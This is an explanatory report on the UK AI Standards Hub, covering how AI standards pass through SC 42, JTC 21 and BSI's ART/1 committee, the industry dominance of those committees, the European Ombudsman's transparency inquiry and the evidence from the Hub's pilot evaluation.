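# The UK AI Standards Hub and the debate over who writes AI standards

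## What the AI Standards Hub is and how AI standards are made

The UK AI Standards Hub ("the Hub") informs people about standards for artificial intelligence, trains them to use those standards and encourages them to help write new ones. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the Alan Turing Institute launched it in October 2022. A standard is a published document that sets out terms, requirements or methods a committee has agreed by consensus. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

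Standards increasingly supply the detail of AI rules. A law may require a company to manage the risks of its system, while a standard specifies what managing them involves. Critics argue that the wrong people write these standards, because large companies dominate the committees while academics and civil society (consumer groups, trade unions, human rights organisations) have little say. The debate also concerns openness. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the European Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

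### From proposal to published standard

Expert committees, not national standards bodies, write standards, according to a slide that BSI (2023) showed to accountants. A standards body runs the committees, organises the votes and publishes the result. For AI the main international committee is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It dates from 2017, and according to ISO the American standards body, ANSI, provides its secretariat.

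ISO/IEC 5259-1 is a useful standard to trace because it went through SC 42 and then the European system. It defines terms and concepts for data quality in machine learning.

A standard like this starts as a proposal, usually from a national standards body. Only countries vote on it. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rule book, two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must be in favour. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of them must also name experts to do the work, which stops popular proposals that too few countries will staff.

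Those experts write a working draft, in which much of the standard's wording takes shape. National bodies nominate them, but in the working group they speak for themselves, not their countries. Organisations in formal liaison with the committee can also send people. The group does not hold a formal vote at this stage. Its convenor judges whether it has reached consensus, which in ISO and IEC usage means general agreement without sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important interest. Under the definition BSI quotes, "consensus need not imply unanimity", so a group can go ahead despite a lone objector once it has tried to meet the objection. The standards bodies do not pay for the experts' time, so employers or the experts themselves bear the cost.

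Once the text is reasonably stable, it goes out as a committee draft, and from then on the feedback comes from countries. Each national body collects comments from its mirror committee (the domestic committee that follows the work of an international one) and submits them clause by clause, and the working group has to respond to them.

The public enquiry is the first stage at which outsiders can easily see the text. National members of ISO and IEC have twelve weeks to vote on the draft. In the UK, BSI posts it online during this period, and members of the public can comment without paying or joining a committee, though they cannot vote. The British mirror committee considers the comments and settles the UK position. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If the comments lead to technical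 changes, a final draft goes to a second vote, which is a simple yes or no. Otherwise the text goes straight to publication. ISO and its national members sell copies of the published standard, which helps to fund the system.

This process commonly takes about three years, which is a long time in AI. Companies were already adopting AI agents quickly while ISO's work on guidance for them was at "the early roadmapping stage", according to Pratt in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, an account of the Hub's March 2026 summit written for the non-profit Partnership on AI.

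### The British route into the committees

British experts can join SC 42's work only through ART/1, BSI's national committee on AI. BSI's *Artificial intelligence committee* describes ART/1 as feeding UK views into SC 42 and its European counterpart, JTC 21. ART/1 had 118 members in 2023, and its membership includes representatives of companies, universities, charities and trade associations, as well as some individual experts. BSI can nominate a member to an SC 42 or JTC 21 working group, where they may help draft standards. Voting is by country, so ART/1 agrees a position and BSI casts the UK's vote.

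In June 2026, BSI's project list for its *ART/1* committee showed 110 pieces of work in progress and 45 published documents. Besides mirroring the two larger committees, ART/1 can produce purely national standards.

JTC 21 is a joint committee of CEN, the European standards body for general subjects, and CENELEC, the body for electrotechnical ones. Denmark's standards body provides the secretariat. The committee adopts suitable international standards, including those of SC 42, and writes its own where Europe needs something different. Its formal scope, reproduced in iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, is to "underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values".

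British experts can still take part in this work after Brexit because CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies, not EU institutions. In 2021 they rewrote their membership rules to keep BSI in. BFPA's *New membership categories pave the way for the UK* (2021), a notice from a British trade association, lists three categories of full membership. One is for states that have an agreement with the EU and can show convergent or compatible market regulation. The general assemblies confirmed BSI's place in November 2021. According to BMTA's *BSI continues membership of CEN and CENELEC* (2022), BSI kept its seats on the technical boards and its rights to run committees, take part in technical work and propose new projects, and only its representation in the governing bodies changed. BSI remains a member, and ART/1 was still mirroring JTC 21 in mid-2026.

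Every member, whatever its category, must adopt European standards identically and withdraw national standards that conflict with them, as CEN and CENELEC (2021) stressed when they announced the new rules. For example, BSI first published ISO/IEC 5259-1 as BS ISO/IEC 5259-1:2024, a British adoption of the international text. It withdrew that edition on 3 June 2025, and the AI Standards Hub's database now lists BS EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025, where "EN" marks a European standard. Standards that JTC 21 adopts therefore become British Standards, whether or not the UK has a law like the EU's.

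BSI's rights have one large exception. A 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation regulation reserves decisions on standards requested by the Commission, including whether to adopt them, for the national standards bodies of EU and European Economic Area countries. British experts can therefore help write the standards that support the EU's AI law, but BSI cannot vote on whether to adopt them.

### What a standard does in law

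The Commission's request can lead to a harmonised standard. This is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law, and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities take a product that follows the standard to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but most companies have a strong incentive to do so because they would otherwise have to show that their own method meets those requirements.

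For AI, that law is the EU AI Act, which puts its heaviest technical demands on "high-risk" systems. JTC 21 has been writing the supporting standards. One of the first, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, came out in the summer of 2026. On 19 October the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) called it the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI. The presumption of conformity covers only the subject of the standard, so a provider that follows EN 18286 has still not shown that its system is, for example, accurate or secure against attack.

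The EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. If harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, known as common specifications.

The UK has nothing equivalent for AI. Its "designated standards" play a similar role under British product law and draw on European standards, but the UK has no general AI statute for an AI standard to support. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) describes a framework that relies on existing laws and regulators in areas such as data protection, competition, product safety and employment.

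The change from Keir Starmer's government to Andy Burnham's in 2026 has not altered this so far, although ministers now talk more readily about legislation. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary," and gave the government's AI Security Institute a significant role in shaping the understanding of technical standards. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It also pointed out that the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Burnham told Parliament on 30 November that common international principles should come before further national legislation. *Britain prioritises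 international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government has set no timetable for an AI bill.

AI standards in the UK are therefore mostly voluntary, and any effect they have comes through the market. A customer may write a standard into a contract, or a supplier may pay an outside firm to certify that it complies with one. Such certification is part of AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems or the organisations behind them. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the Starmer government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses whether certification and testing bodies are competent and impartial.

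### What the Hub does

The Hub grew out of the National AI Strategy, the government's ten-year plan, published in 2021. Its activities were still undecided when ministers announced it, and ITPro's *AI Standards Hub will help UK businesses improve AI governance* reported that the Turing would work them out through roundtables. The six roundtables were for established AI developers, large companies buying AI, start-ups, regulators, civil society and consumer groups, and people already working with standards bodies. The partners also surveyed more than 300 people. In its launch post, the Hub said that most respondents thought AI standards were highly relevant to their goals but had very little experience of them. It named civil society, small companies and academic researchers as underrepresented in standards work.

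The government supported a pilot, which DSIT's *AI Standards Hub* dates from October 2022 to March 2023. The department then paid outside reviewers to evaluate it. Of the founding partners, the Turing, the national institute for data science and AI, led the work and supplied policy research and links to universities. BSI brought its knowledge of the standards system and its status as the national standards body. NPL, which maintains the country's primary measurement standards, contributed expertise in measurement. Measurement is difficult in AI because two tests meant to measure the same property can easily disagree.

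The work falls into four parts, which the Hub calls pillars:

- a searchable database of published and developing AI standards, which held nearly 300 entries at launch, with further libraries of laws and policy documents
- community work, meaning events, workshops and online forums
- training, through e-learning and in-person courses, on how committees operate as well as on what standards contain
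- research, such as surveys of the field, analyses of gaps and policy recommendations

The Hub has no formal power over standards, since it doesn't write them and has no vote in SC 42, JTC 21 or ART/1. Someone who finishes a Hub course and wants to change a clause in a draft still has to comment through BSI or get a place on ART/1. BSI is a partner in the project to widen participation and also runs ART/1. This makes it easy for the Hub to refer people to the committee, but leaves the Hub poorly placed to change the terms of entry by itself.

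The Hub's partnership has changed since the pilot. The programme for the AI Standards Hub Global Summit, held in Glasgow in March 2026, named UKAS as a partner organisation alongside the three founders. The Hub's "About" page describes UKAS as one of the organisations behind the Hub but still defines the partnership as the original three.

Jean Innes, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, announced her departure in September 2025 after government pressure to concentrate on defence, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). Florian Ostmann, who led the institute's work on the Hub, has moved to the London School of Economics, according to LSE's *Dr Florian Ostmann*. Other Turing staff continue to support the Hub, and several spoke at the Glasgow summit.

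NPL, by contrast, has been expanding. Its new Centre for AI Measurement, which is separate from the Hub, works on methods for testing AI. The centre already had a head by the time of the Glasgow summit, and in September 2026 it opened a call for evidence to help decide which testing problems to tackle first. Crick (2026) places it within the government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*.

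The Hub still appears to depend on public money. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, described it as government-funded in an account of a December 2025 international standards summit, and the Hub acknowledges government support through DSIT. That acknowledgement gives no current budget or end date for the support, and it may be outdated, since the AI minister now works from the Cabinet Office and science has moved to a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

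## Who sits on AI standards committees and what keeps others out

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people who sit on JTC 21. The fullest outside count is in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, so it had an interest in the result, but it explained its method. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and counted people who claimed to be involved or whom posts clearly described as participants. They added a few more from conference profiles and similar pages. This gave them 143 names, not all of which they could confirm.

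| Affiliation | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Not stated | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55%. The article does not identify the remaining 29. They may include civil servants and staff of national standards bodies, but some could represent business. At least two JTC 21 experts work for DIGITALEUROPE, a technology lobby group, and it is unclear which row they belong in.

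The sample is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If the true figure was 200, the researchers missed 57 people. The company and consultancy share would be 39% if none of the 57 came from business, and 68% if all of them did. The real share is probably well inside that range, but the sample alone can't prove a majority. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume a bias in who declares their membership online, but this is debatable, since a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise committee work than a civil servant.

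The Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", although it had no official figures. It defended this majority by saying that highly technical standards need industry's input, and added that civil society was much better represented than in the writing of other safety standards.

### A majority that depends on the consultants

A year later, the European Commission gave a different picture. In a February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry into the process, it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission did not give a response rate or a figure for any single group, and said in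 the same reply that it holds no official statistics.

The two claims may conflict less than they seem to. Corporate Europe Observatory counts consultants with business, but a self-employed consultant might well tick "independent" on a form. If none of the 29 unclassified people represents business, they make up 65 of the 143 together with the academics and civil society, and counting just seven of the 24 consultants with them would leave business in the minority. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, so outsiders cannot tell which way of counting is fairer.

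Neither figure shows much about the largest technology companies. Nearly a quarter of the 54 company representatives, about 13 people, worked for American corporations, and civil society had as many representatives. Several of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources allege that a few American companies dominate JTC 21, but if so, headcount alone does not explain it. How active members are matters more. An officer on one national AI committee told the group that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

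### The British committee

Countries cast the votes, so the membership of their national committees matters too. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 89 members on ART/1. Over half came from industry, one in five were academics, and two members came from civil society. Large corporations and multinationals, including Amazon, Google, Huawei, IBM, Microsoft and Meta, made up a quarter of the committee.

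Euronews (2025), reporting the same investigation, gave the corporate share as 50% in the UK, 56% in France and 58% in the Netherlands. The UK figure differs only slightly from "over half". The civil society share is more striking, at two members out of 89, or about 2%, roughly half the share the researchers found in France.

These categories are a campaign group's. BSI put ART/1's membership at 118 in 2023, so the list of 89 names may be later or partial. The count also does not separate consumer representatives from the rest of civil society, or show how many of the 89 attend meetings and draft text. It reasonably supports the claim that few civil society organisations have a seat on ART/1, but is weak evidence about who has influence there.

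### Time, money and teams

Drafting standards takes a long time, and experts typically pay their own travel and hotel bills. Some national standards bodies also charge a membership fee, which is negligible for a multinational but may not be for a small charity. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*, a guide from the organisation that represents consumers in European standardisation, says that civil society groups need money for the workload and that many will have to hire an outside expert because their staff lack the technical knowledge.

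Independent research supports the complaint about resources. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, drew on interviews with JTC 21 experts. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams because their employers could afford it. Academics and civil society experts were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money for the work.

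JTC 21 has five working groups, and a company with four or five experts can follow most of them, while a lone academic has to choose. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can also offer it as the starting text, and everyone else then has to argue for changes to its wording.

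Multinationals can also join the national body of each country where they have an office, which can sway a convenor who is judging consensus. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to voice very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said she had seen experts from the same company defend each other's comments from different national delegations. These recollections can't establish how often this happens.

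Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, according to the same investigation. Under the rules, heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed, so a company cannot simply use them to cast a country's vote. They do have some leeway in discussion, and one JTC 21 expert said "the real influence is in how you say things."

Critics also point out that Microsoft's Dublin office hosted a plenary in February 2024 and that Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission answered that national standards bodies choose the venues, and that a university hosted the Bath plenary that followed Dublin. Hosting a meeting is weak evidence that a company controls what the committee writes.

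### Procedure and confidentiality

Newcomers have to learn a system that some of their colleagues have worked in for twenty years. One expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. According to SBS's *Annexes survey results* (2024), eight of the 14 EU member states that answered a July 2024 survey had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part. The survey concerned standards of every kind and did not cover the UK.

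Critics and officials describe the confidentiality rules differently. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct as committing participants not to reveal the identity or affiliation of others at a meeting. The European Commission's reply quotes the rule more fully, and in that wording it applies only when someone uses information that is not in the official minutes, and consent lifts it. But the minutes are closed to the public, and under a separate policy working documents should not be shared outside the bodies cooperating in the work. In practice people read the rules broadly. The expert from the non-profit said, "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee."

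Keeping drafts secret probably disadvantages small organisations more than large ones. A company can circulate a draft among its own lawyers and engineers, provided they are registered experts. A charity with one person on the committee would want to ask outside specialists about a difficult clause, but the document policy makes that hard to do before the public enquiry.

### A seat without a vote

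EU law gives four European organisations a right to be heard in standardisation and some funding to exercise it. ANEC represents consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers, ECOS represents environmental groups, and Small Business Standards (SBS) represents small firms. ANEC can send a representative to any CEN or CENELEC committee or working group and submit opinions on drafts, but it cannot vote.

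A consumer expert may therefore persuade the working group but still lose the vote among countries. To prevent that, consumer organisations need allies on the national committees, which means finding people and money in many countries.

International committees are even harder to enter. The four organisations have no automatic place in ISO and IEC work, and Dornier said that attending those committees as well would double the resources required. Yet JTC 21 draws heavily on that work. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC documents. Six of the seven ISO/IEC documents with a named editor had an editor from a company. Up-to-date figures on who takes part in SC 42 are lacking. The most recent study of ISO participation that the group could find, from 2004, showed that non-governmental organisations made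 up 3% of participants.

### Companies do not always want the same thing

The 78 people from companies and consultancies did not necessarily share the same interests. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee, and whose interests can differ from those of the American companies. JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that global players want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones. Shrishak pointed out that this helps companies that sell in several jurisdictions much more than it helps small firms. A testing company such as DEKRA, which had two people on the committee, may gain from strict requirements that a software company would rather avoid.

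A dispute over quality management is the best evidence of the largest companies' power. SC 42 had already produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, edited by a Microsoft employee. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard under the EU AI Act. Opponents objected that it deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products. The European Commission also found that ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

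JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from it elsewhere. The argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year. SBS, the small firms' organisation, convened the working group responsible, which agreed its draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). That draft became EN 18286. The large companies had supplied the starting point, but they did not get it adopted unchanged. The Commission's objection probably mattered a lot, because a standard it would not cite would have been of little use to anyone.

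### Remedies tried in Europe

Public funding is the oldest remedy for exclusion from standards committees. On average the EU gives ANEC €1.37 million a year in operating grants, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, while SBS has received €1.65 million in project grants, according to the European Commission. These sums cover all kinds of standards, not just those for AI. The Commission's evaluation found that EU funding offsets most of the four organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part, the governance of standards bodies and a shortage of skills.

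Within JTC 21, SBS and ETUC proposed a task group on inclusiveness, which began work in January 2023, chaired by an ETUC representative. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) describes the group's plans, which included public workshops and performance indicators for working groups to check their own practice. The group has produced a regular newsletter with about 500 subscribers. It also produced the 2025 questionnaire and, in response to the results, proposed measures, which are on the same closed platform as the questionnaire. The newsletter makes the process easier to follow from outside, but there is no public evidence that the task group has changed who writes the drafts.

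ANEC has tried to bring more consumer experts into AI standards work. With money from the European AI & Society Fund, it set up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight EU countries, who met in Brussels in April 2025 for training and talks with Commission officials. If all nine became active in JTC 21, that would be a large addition compared with the 13 civil society members in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. ANEC also produced a checklist for judging whether draft standards protect fundamental rights, which groups can use when commenting at the enquiry stage. ANEC reports the meetings and training but does not identify any clause that changed as a result.

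Individual experts can apply to StandICT, an EU programme that the European Commission describes as funding "experts in need". ANEC recommends it to civil society groups as a possible source of money. Neither the Commission nor ANEC says how many civil society experts on AI have received a grant, or whether they stayed on the committee after the grant ended.

Pressure to finish the standards has meanwhile worked against wider participation. In October 2025, ETUC reported, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures for JTC 21's late standards. The board asked for small groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts before sending them to the full working groups for information and final comments. It kept the public enquiry but allowed a standard to be published straight after a successful one, without the usual formal vote. The small groups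 favoured people who were already doing most of the drafting over newcomers such as a newly trained consumer expert. Some experts objected, and the chair drew up an implementation plan that ETUC's newsletter describes as taking their concerns into account.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about secrecy to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it on policy.

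European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. She noted that the Commission had told the complainant it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She found this hard to reconcile with the EU Court of Justice's ruling that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

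In its reply, the European Commission accepted the duty to monitor. Seven of its officials were following JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 it had reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found several problems. It conceded little on openness. In 2024 the Court had recognised an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, but the Commission argued that this applies only once it has cited a standard in the Official Journal. It said that a draft has no legal effect before then, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On affiliations, it said the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

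The Commission also rejected the comparison with its expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose expertise it needs. This is a good reason not to copy the whole set of rules, but it doesn't apply to the more modest request to publish who employs each expert, since disclosure would exclude nobody. The Commission's only response to that request was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

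Anjinho was not satisfied on this point and wrote to the Commission again in April 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure might extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

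The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, subjected their work to meaningful review and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

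The inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, so its outcome does not show that JTC 21 is balanced. The suggestions are not binding, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. If those two bodies published affiliations, the list would also show who employs the British experts BSI nominates to JTC 21.

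## What the Hub has done to widen participation, and with what results

The Hub accepts much of the critics' case. *Participating in standards development*, its page for newcomers, says that NGOs and small firms can "find it difficult to contribute to and maintain involvement" in standards work. The Hub describes empowering underrepresented groups as core to its mission, and tells readers that anyone on its platform is already on the way to becoming an active participant.

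Someone who has found the Hub's website still has several steps to take before they can change the wording of a standard. They have to find out that a committee is writing a standard that matters to them, learn how the process works and comment on a draft. To have much say, they will usually also need a seat on a committee, where they have to persuade others to accept their wording. People can drop out at every step, and most of the Hub's activities help with the early ones.

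### From the database to the committee

The Hub's free database helps with the first step. Florian Ostmann, who was then leading the Hub's work at the Turing, discussed it in December 2024 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN conference. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #44 Building Trust with Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2024), he said that no such database had existed before, so organisations with little time struggled to choose a project to work on. He added that the Hub tends to avoid the phrase "technical standards" because it makes people think the content is always highly technical.

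The consultancy Oxford Information Labs evaluated the Hub's pilot for DSIT. Its report, *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023), reported that the database held 346 standards by the end of the pilot in March 2023 and that users had searched it more than 6,000 times.

The Hub also offers training, and had seven e-learning modules by the end of the pilot. Some of its modules explain how standards bodies work, which is useful whatever the technology. One interviewee from civil society complained that standards organisations give newcomers no introduction to their "very boring documents". The interviewee thought training like the Hub's helped people go beyond "just turning up and casting a vote".

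Regulators also needed help, telling the Hub that they did not understand standards well enough and lacked the time to influence them. A small charity is unlikely to find the time more easily. The Hub set up a forum for regulators, which grew from 21 to 71 people during the pilot and drew in 25 regulatory bodies.

At the 2024 forum, an audience member who had spent three years on an Indian-Australian blockchain standards project said that most people stayed away because taking part was not feasible, not because they were unaware that standards mattered. The work was unpaid and took a lot of time. Ostmann agreed that this was a really important point, and said that lowering the barrier to contributing was probably where the Hub could make the biggest difference.

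The database makes commenting somewhat easier because it links to the BSI website where drafts are open for comment. Users followed those links 793 times during the pilot, and the Hub recommended that people comment on four drafts. Taylor and colleagues do not report how many people went on to submit a comment. They also mention that BSI tried to involve new people in commenting to ART/1, the British committee. They call this innovative, but do not say how many people responded or what ART/1 did with their comments.

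The Hub has made the most progress with one-off workshops. Ostmann described joining a committee as a daunting commitment for many organisations, so the Hub worked with standards bodies, including CEN and CENELEC, and with working group chairs to offer a smaller one. In the workshops, civil society organisations review a standard under development and answer specific questions about it, which the committee can then consider. Ostmann said that feedback had been positive and that another workshop, on the European standard for AI risk management, would probably follow in February 2025.

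This is probably the Hub's most useful activity for a small charity, since a day's work is much easier to justify than years on a committee. It also brings in outside views while the text can still change. But if another expert objects to the charity's suggestion, the charity won't be there to defend it and must rely on a committee member to do so.

The Hub's workshop at the 2023 Internet Governance Forum was less directly connected to drafting standards. Alania (2023), in *Unlocking the potential of AI standards through multi-stakeholder collaboration*, lists speakers from the British and Singaporean governments, Australia's national science agency and the Responsible AI Institute, whose director gave a civil society perspective on Canada's work. DSIT's speaker, Nikita Bhangu, said that governments, too, often lack the resources and expertise to take part. The panel agreed on the problem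 and on the need for international cooperation. The workshop was about participation, and Alania mentions no draft that the audience could comment on.

The Hub has no vote, so it can do little directly about the last two steps, getting a committee seat and influencing the text.

### What the pilot evaluation measured

The evaluation of the pilot is still the only published assessment of the Hub's results. DSIT, which had put about £1.3 million into the pilot, surveyed the Hub's users between mid-February and mid-March 2023 and interviewed 16 of them. The consultants analysed the answers, read the partners' monitoring reports and sent a questionnaire to the three partners and DSIT. Some users may have softened their criticism because they were answering the pilot's funder.

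The Hub had 869 user accounts but received only 29 responses to the survey, or about 3%. Taylor and colleagues warn readers to treat the percentages with caution and point out that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply.

In the best-known result, 68% of respondents agreed that the Hub was helping the UK's AI community to influence and engage in the development of standards. Only 25 people answered that question, of whom 17 agreed, five were neutral and three disagreed. Even if they had been a random sample of users, the share of all users who agreed could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to a little over 80%.

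The scoring was also generous. Respondents gave a mark from 1 to 10, and the evaluators counted 6 or above as positive, so someone who thought the Hub was helping slightly would have counted the same as an enthusiast. The evaluators labelled everyone in this group "promoters", a term market researchers normally reserve for people who give a 9 or 10.

DSIT left out these details when it published the evaluation in October 2023. Its summary says that "nearly 70%" of respondents agreed, without giving the number of people. It also reports that 82.4% thought the Hub was a good place to collaborate and share knowledge. In a survey of 29 people, that figure can only be 14 out of 17.

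The summary also reports that 67% agreed that the Hub was giving the UK an internationally recognised voice in the development of standards. The evaluation prints this statement with two different results, 67% of 24 people and 56% of 25. The questionnaire had three similar statements, about standards, markets and policy, so the lower figure probably belongs to the one about markets or the one about policy.

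The usage data are more reliable than the opinions. The private sector was the largest group of Hub users, at 35.8%. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held over half the places on ART/1, so the Hub's users may be a more mixed group than the committee's members. The comparison is rough because the two sources define their categories differently and some Hub users did not state an affiliation.

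Nobody measured how many users later joined a committee, or whether any of them changed a standard. The partners suggested tracking the percentage increase in UK participation. Taylor and colleagues recommended indicators with targets, for which the pilot's figures could serve as a baseline.

Standards take years to write, so it would be unfair to hold the missing results against a six-month pilot. But the evaluators allowed for this by treating any step towards the Hub's goals as positive, which made an unfavourable verdict unlikely. Their conclusion that the pilot was "extremely successful" is reasonable if it means that the partners built what they had promised and that the users who replied mostly liked it, but it is not evidence that the people writing AI standards have changed.

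The interviews support this more modest reading. People from civil society were among the most positive about the Hub, and valued it for contacts as well as information. Interviewees also said it encouraged involvement in standards bodies, but most said they could not judge its effect on the adoption of standards.

### Fellowships, travel money and a second evaluation

The partners listed "limited involvement of civil society" among the pilot's problems, and proposed training and support to help these groups contribute. They also noted that interest was concentrated around London, and suggested events in other cities and money for travel. A third problem was moving from discussion to collaboration, which they thought needed more funding for community projects. Separately, they raised the idea of a fellowship programme for people taking part in standards development.

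The Hub has done some of this. By late 2024 it had a strand of work for civil society, which included the drafting workshops, and in 2026 it took its summit to Glasgow. There is no sign that it has set up a fellowship or travel fund of its own.

The nearest equivalent came from the government three years later. DSIT's *International Digital Technical Standards Grant Scheme 2026-29* offers £250,000 a year for three years, in awards of £2,500 to £40,000. The money can pay for placements, including a stipend or part of a salary, travel to international meetings, and membership fees where necessary. Applications closed in September 2026, and DSIT planned to confirm the awards at the end of October.

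The scheme covers the right kinds of cost but is a poor fit for civil society. Its suggested target groups include students, researchers, early-career professionals, educators and small firms, but not charities, consumer groups or trade unions. Individual applicants must study or work at a UK university, and organisations must be either academic institutions or companies. A charity that is also a registered company might qualify, since applicants can give a Charity Commission number, but the call does not invite charities to apply.

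The scheme also covers all digital standards, from mobile networks to the web, so AI projects have to compete with others for the money. Projects must relate to a body on DSIT's list, which includes the joint ISO and IEC committee that SC 42 belongs to, but not CEN or CENELEC. On a plain reading, a British expert could get funding to work on international AI standards but not on the European ones that JTC 21 is writing. For comparison, the EU's StandICT programme, which also covered digital standards in general, set aside €2,925,000 for European specialists over nine calls ending in June 2025, according to StandICT.eu's *Guidelines for Applicants to Fellowship* (2024).

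*Shaping Tomorrow*, the UK government's digital standards strategy published in June 2026, commits the government to identifying and addressing "systemic barriers to participation" and names the Hub as one way of providing support. The government also promises to monitor UK participation in standards work and to report publicly on its progress every year.

This could eventually supply the figures missing from the pilot evaluation, but only if officials count the right things. The strategy gives priority to technologies and organisations that are strategically important, risky or good for growth and jobs, so officials could count British experts without recording how many come from civil society. The government also says it will champion an "inclusive, multistakeholder, industry-led approach", but does not explain what should happen when industry's leadership gets in the way of including others.

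A second evaluation may provide more detail. The government awarded the contract for it on 14 August 2025, according to its procurement site, Contracts Finder (2025). DSIT's order form, *AI Standards Hub Evaluation (Phase 2)*, names the consultancy Europe Economics as the supplier and gives the period under review as April 2023 to March 2025. The contract was worth £49,860, according to Stotles' *AI Standards Hub Evaluation (Phase 2)*, a listing on a commercial procurement database.

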